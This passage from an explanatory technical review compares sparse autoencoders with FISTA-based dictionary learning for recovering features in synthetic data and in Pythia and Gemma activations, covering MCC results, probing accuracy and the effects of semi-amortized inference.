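(0.8 z₁ + 0.6 z₂) a₁ + (0.8 z₂ − 0.6 z₁) a₂

The first latent responds to both features. If their strengths vary independently and by the same amount, its correlation with the first feature is 0.8, the same as the dot product between the learned atom and the true direction. A better search can't help here because the reconstruction is already perfect. With more atoms than dimensions, the search can choose between many combinations, but all of them use the wrong directions.

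Training can correct the error because it can change the dictionary. An input that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, has an L1 penalty of 1 with the true atoms and 1.4 with the learned ones. Over many such inputs, rotating the learned atoms back toward the true ones lowers the average loss. FISTA keeps the dictionary fixed and adjusts only the coefficients, so it can't make this correction.

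The learned atoms were far from the true features in most of the SAEs. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms and features was only about 0.2 to 0.35. A similarity of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 76 degrees. The atoms' lengths were about right, and correcting the lengths did not help.

The encoders also activated the wrong latents. With ten of 5,000 features present, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents, roughly one of them correct. The TopK encoder activated ten, usually none of them correct. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues refitted the coefficients of the active latents by least squares, the MCC fell. Such a refit can only lower the reconstruction error, so better reconstruction came with worse recovery here.

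### The TopK exception and the weak penalty

The TopK SAE trained on 100 features had much better atoms, with an average similarity of 0.93 to the true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an MCC of about 0.87 for this dictionary on new combinations. That score apparently comes from running FISTA over the dictionary, since a dictionary can't produce codes by itself. In another experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's MCC leveled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. If the two experiments are comparable, replacing the encoder roughly doubled the MCC.

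This would fit O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a search helps when it has the true dictionary. It also means that "the dictionary is the bottleneck" is too general, because the encoder can be the larger problem where the atoms are nearly right. It is unclear whether TopK keeps this advantage with more features. According to the text, the advantage disappears at large sizes, but according to a figure caption, the similarity is above 0.9 at every size.

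The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may have learned poor atoms because they were hardly sparse. With 100 features, they activated about 90% of their latents, and only about a tenth of those were correct, which is no better than choosing latents at random. When an SAE uses nearly all its latents on every input, training does little to align each one with a feature. The training penalty of 0.0001 was probably too weak. The later test varied FISTA's λ but not the SAEs' training penalty, so it does not address this problem.

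Another sign of poor training is that the JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 inputs. People who train SAEs on language models normally adjust the penalty until they get a reasonable L0, so the results for these two designs are weaker evidence about well-tuned SAEs than the TopK results are.

### Learning the dictionary with FISTA

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by the classical method of alternating between finding codes, here with FISTA, and updating atoms. With 100 features, its MCC rose from about 0.5 after training on 100 inputs to 0.98 after 1,000. The TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, so a lack of data does not explain their failure at this size.

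The better codes were also more useful on new combinations. With up to 500 features, a classifier trained on DL-FISTA's codes was right 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. Classifiers trained on SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the linear classifier.

An SAE's dictionary can still be a useful starting point. With 100 features, DL-FISTA reached an MCC of 0.94 within five rounds of updates when it started from the TopK SAE's atoms, compared with about 50 rounds when it started from random atoms. Both versions ended with the same score, so the SAE's errors did not lead DL-FISTA to a worse solution.

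With 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's MCC was only about 0.3, which may be little better than chance. In the experiment with 100 features, FISTA scored 0.30 with the untrained, random atoms that DL-FISTA started from, because the matching always finds some latents that happen to correlate with the true features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues infer that scalable dictionary learning is the main open problem. However, their experiment gave every method 5,000 training inputs, however many features there were. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature occurs in only about five inputs. With 100 features, DL-FISTA needed 1,000 inputs to succeed, or about 100 occurrences per feature. Matching that with 10,000 features would require 100,000 inputs.

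There were also twice as many atoms as training inputs, so DL-FISTA could have memorized each input as an atom. Doing so would lower the L1 penalty, so the true dictionary does not minimize the loss on a training set this small. Under the true dictionary, an input with ten features of average strength 0.5 has coefficients that sum to about 5, but an atom that copies the input needs a coefficient of only about 1.8, the typical length of such an input.

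The failure at 10,000 features may therefore be due more to a lack of data than to the algorithm. Choi and colleagues, who also trained dictionaries with FISTA, recovered up to 12,288 features almost perfectly. The SAEs in the larger experiments also had too little data, so the results with 100 features are better evidence of how the methods compare.

### Probing Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested DL-FISTA on real activations using eight text-classification datasets from *SAEBench*, on topics such as product reviews, news and programming languages. For each method, they trained a classifier on the codes and tested it on new texts. They describe no limit on the number of latents the classifier could use. If it used them all, the test measured how much information the codes preserve, not whether single latents correspond to concepts.

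| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Activations themselves | 92.21% | 95.62% |

The caption of the paper's table of Pythia results wrongly names Gemma-2-2B, apparently copied from the table before it, but the text makes clear which model each set of figures belongs to.

The difference on Pythia is too small to mean much. Each test set contained 1,000 examples, so the difference of 0.17 percentage points amounts to about 14 of 8,000 answers. The uncertainty over three runs was 0.07 points for DL-FISTA and 0.16 for the classifier on raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the dictionaries for Pythia on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the hundreds of millions common for SAEs, so the SAE may not have been a strong baseline.

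The result on Gemma is firmer. DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its dictionary had 16,384 atoms, so the method can run at a realistic size. But DL-FISTA and the SAE differed in both dictionary and inference, so the comparison does not show what FISTA would add to an existing SAE. Probing codes that FISTA computed with the TopK SAE's dictionary would have separated the two effects. A denser code can also preserve more information, so a fair comparison would need codes with the same L0.

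These tests used familiar kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so their main result about new combinations has not been tested on language models.

### Inference during training

DL-FISTA's better atoms at small sizes came from using FISTA throughout training. Bad inference during training can therefore produce a bad dictionary, even if better inference can't repair it afterwards. Vafaii and colleagues tested this connection with BeFOND, an iterative method without an encoder, in which latents compete much as in the locally competitive algorithm. When they removed this competition on synthetic data, the method learned less accurate atoms, and the drop in accuracy was larger when the features overlapped more.

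They also trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents and 50 million tokens. With one latent per concept, its probing accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. The gap was wider on RAVEL, a test of whether you can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. BeFOND scored 0.827 and a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.748.

But another method that computed its codes iteratively scored 75.1% and 0.685 on the same tests, below the one-pass SAEs, so computing codes iteratively during training does not guarantee a good dictionary. This method learned its atoms with Adam, a standard optimizer, whereas BeFOND uses an update rule designed to help rare features catch up with common ones. The two methods also differ in their inference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

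### A conflicting result with a fixed dictionary

Results from *SAEBench*-style tests on language models are more favorable to replacing the encoder. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes several failures of SAEs to using one encoder for all inputs. These failures include feature absorption, latents that never activate, and feature splitting, in which several latents divide one concept between them. The paper compares ordinary encoding with semi-amortized inference, which improves the encoder's code with a few steps of ISTA, and non-amortized inference, which computes the code from scratch. According to the abstract, both alternatives significantly reduced the failures.

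The dictionary seems to have stayed fixed in these comparisons. Vafaii and colleagues discuss them as refinements over a fixed pretrained dictionary. A summary of *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* on the website Paper Notes likewise describes one decoder shared by all three kinds of inference, with λ adjusted so that the codes were about equally dense. The experiment is thus close in design to the three codes of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, but on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. The summary gives these figures:

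| SAE | Inference | Normalized error | Latents never active | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | semi-amortized | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.134 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | semi-amortized | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.000 |

If these figures are accurate, the Pythia encoder was not working properly. One can get a normalized error of 1 by returning the same vector for every input, so an error of 1.499 is worse than having no encoder. A few steps of ISTA would improve almost any code that bad, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much a search adds to an encoder that works.

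The fall in absorption on Gemma, from 0.923 to zero, is also hard to interpret. Minimizing an L1-penalized loss should not undo absorption that is already in the atoms. Either most of the measured absorption came from the encoder rather than the atoms, or the score reflects something else in ISTA's codes. In a test on a BatchTopK SAE, going from 5 to 50 steps cut the error from 0.477 to 0.046, but the absorption rate rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121.

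Vafaii and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Further ISTA steps improved reconstruction but barely changed the BatchTopK SAE's probing scores. Non-amortized inference made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and left more latents inactive in an ordinary SAE on Pythia. In an appendix, they report that semi-amortized and non-amortized inference both produced more selective probes on Pythia-160M and generally higher scores when latents were changed to influence the generated text.

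The paper's own proposal, LocA-SAE, goes back to one-pass encoding. It sorts the latents into eight groups by how much the activations that trigger them vary, and gives each group its own encoder. It left no latents inactive on Gemma, but Vafaii and colleagues note that it scored below an ordinary SAE on the probing tests.

### Why the two experiments can disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. MCC compares every latent with a true feature over the whole range of strengths, so a wrong atom directly limits the score. A probe only needs a latent that is active on the right texts. For example, a latent's atom might have a similarity of 0.8 to a concept, while its encoder also activates it on unrelated texts because of superposition noise. A search that removes those false activations makes the latent more selective without bringing its atom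 any closer to the concept.

The intervention scores allow a similar explanation. An intervention that adds or removes a latent's atom shifts the model's activations along the same direction whichever method computed the code. With a fixed dictionary, better inference could therefore raise the score only by changing which latent the experimenters select for a concept, where they intervene, or how strongly. This would be a practical gain, but it would not show that the atoms match features the model uses.

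The dictionaries also differed. Most of those that Barin-Pacela and colleagues searched were so poor that better inference could improve little. FISTA seems to have helped most with the exception, TopK with 100 features. SAEs trained on language models might be closer to that exception, but nobody can measure the angle between their atoms and the true features. Google DeepMind found in 2024 that gradient pursuit improved reconstruction, but this doesn't show that the atoms were close to the true features, since wrong atoms can also reconstruct activations well.

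Finally, a few steps of ISTA do not complete the search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the starting point made no difference once FISTA had converged. If semi-amortized and non-amortized codes differ under the same dictionary and λ, at least one has probably not reached the minimum. A short refinement keeps part of the encoder's choice of latents, so its effect on interpretability may come from combining that choice with the search, and could change if the search ran longer.
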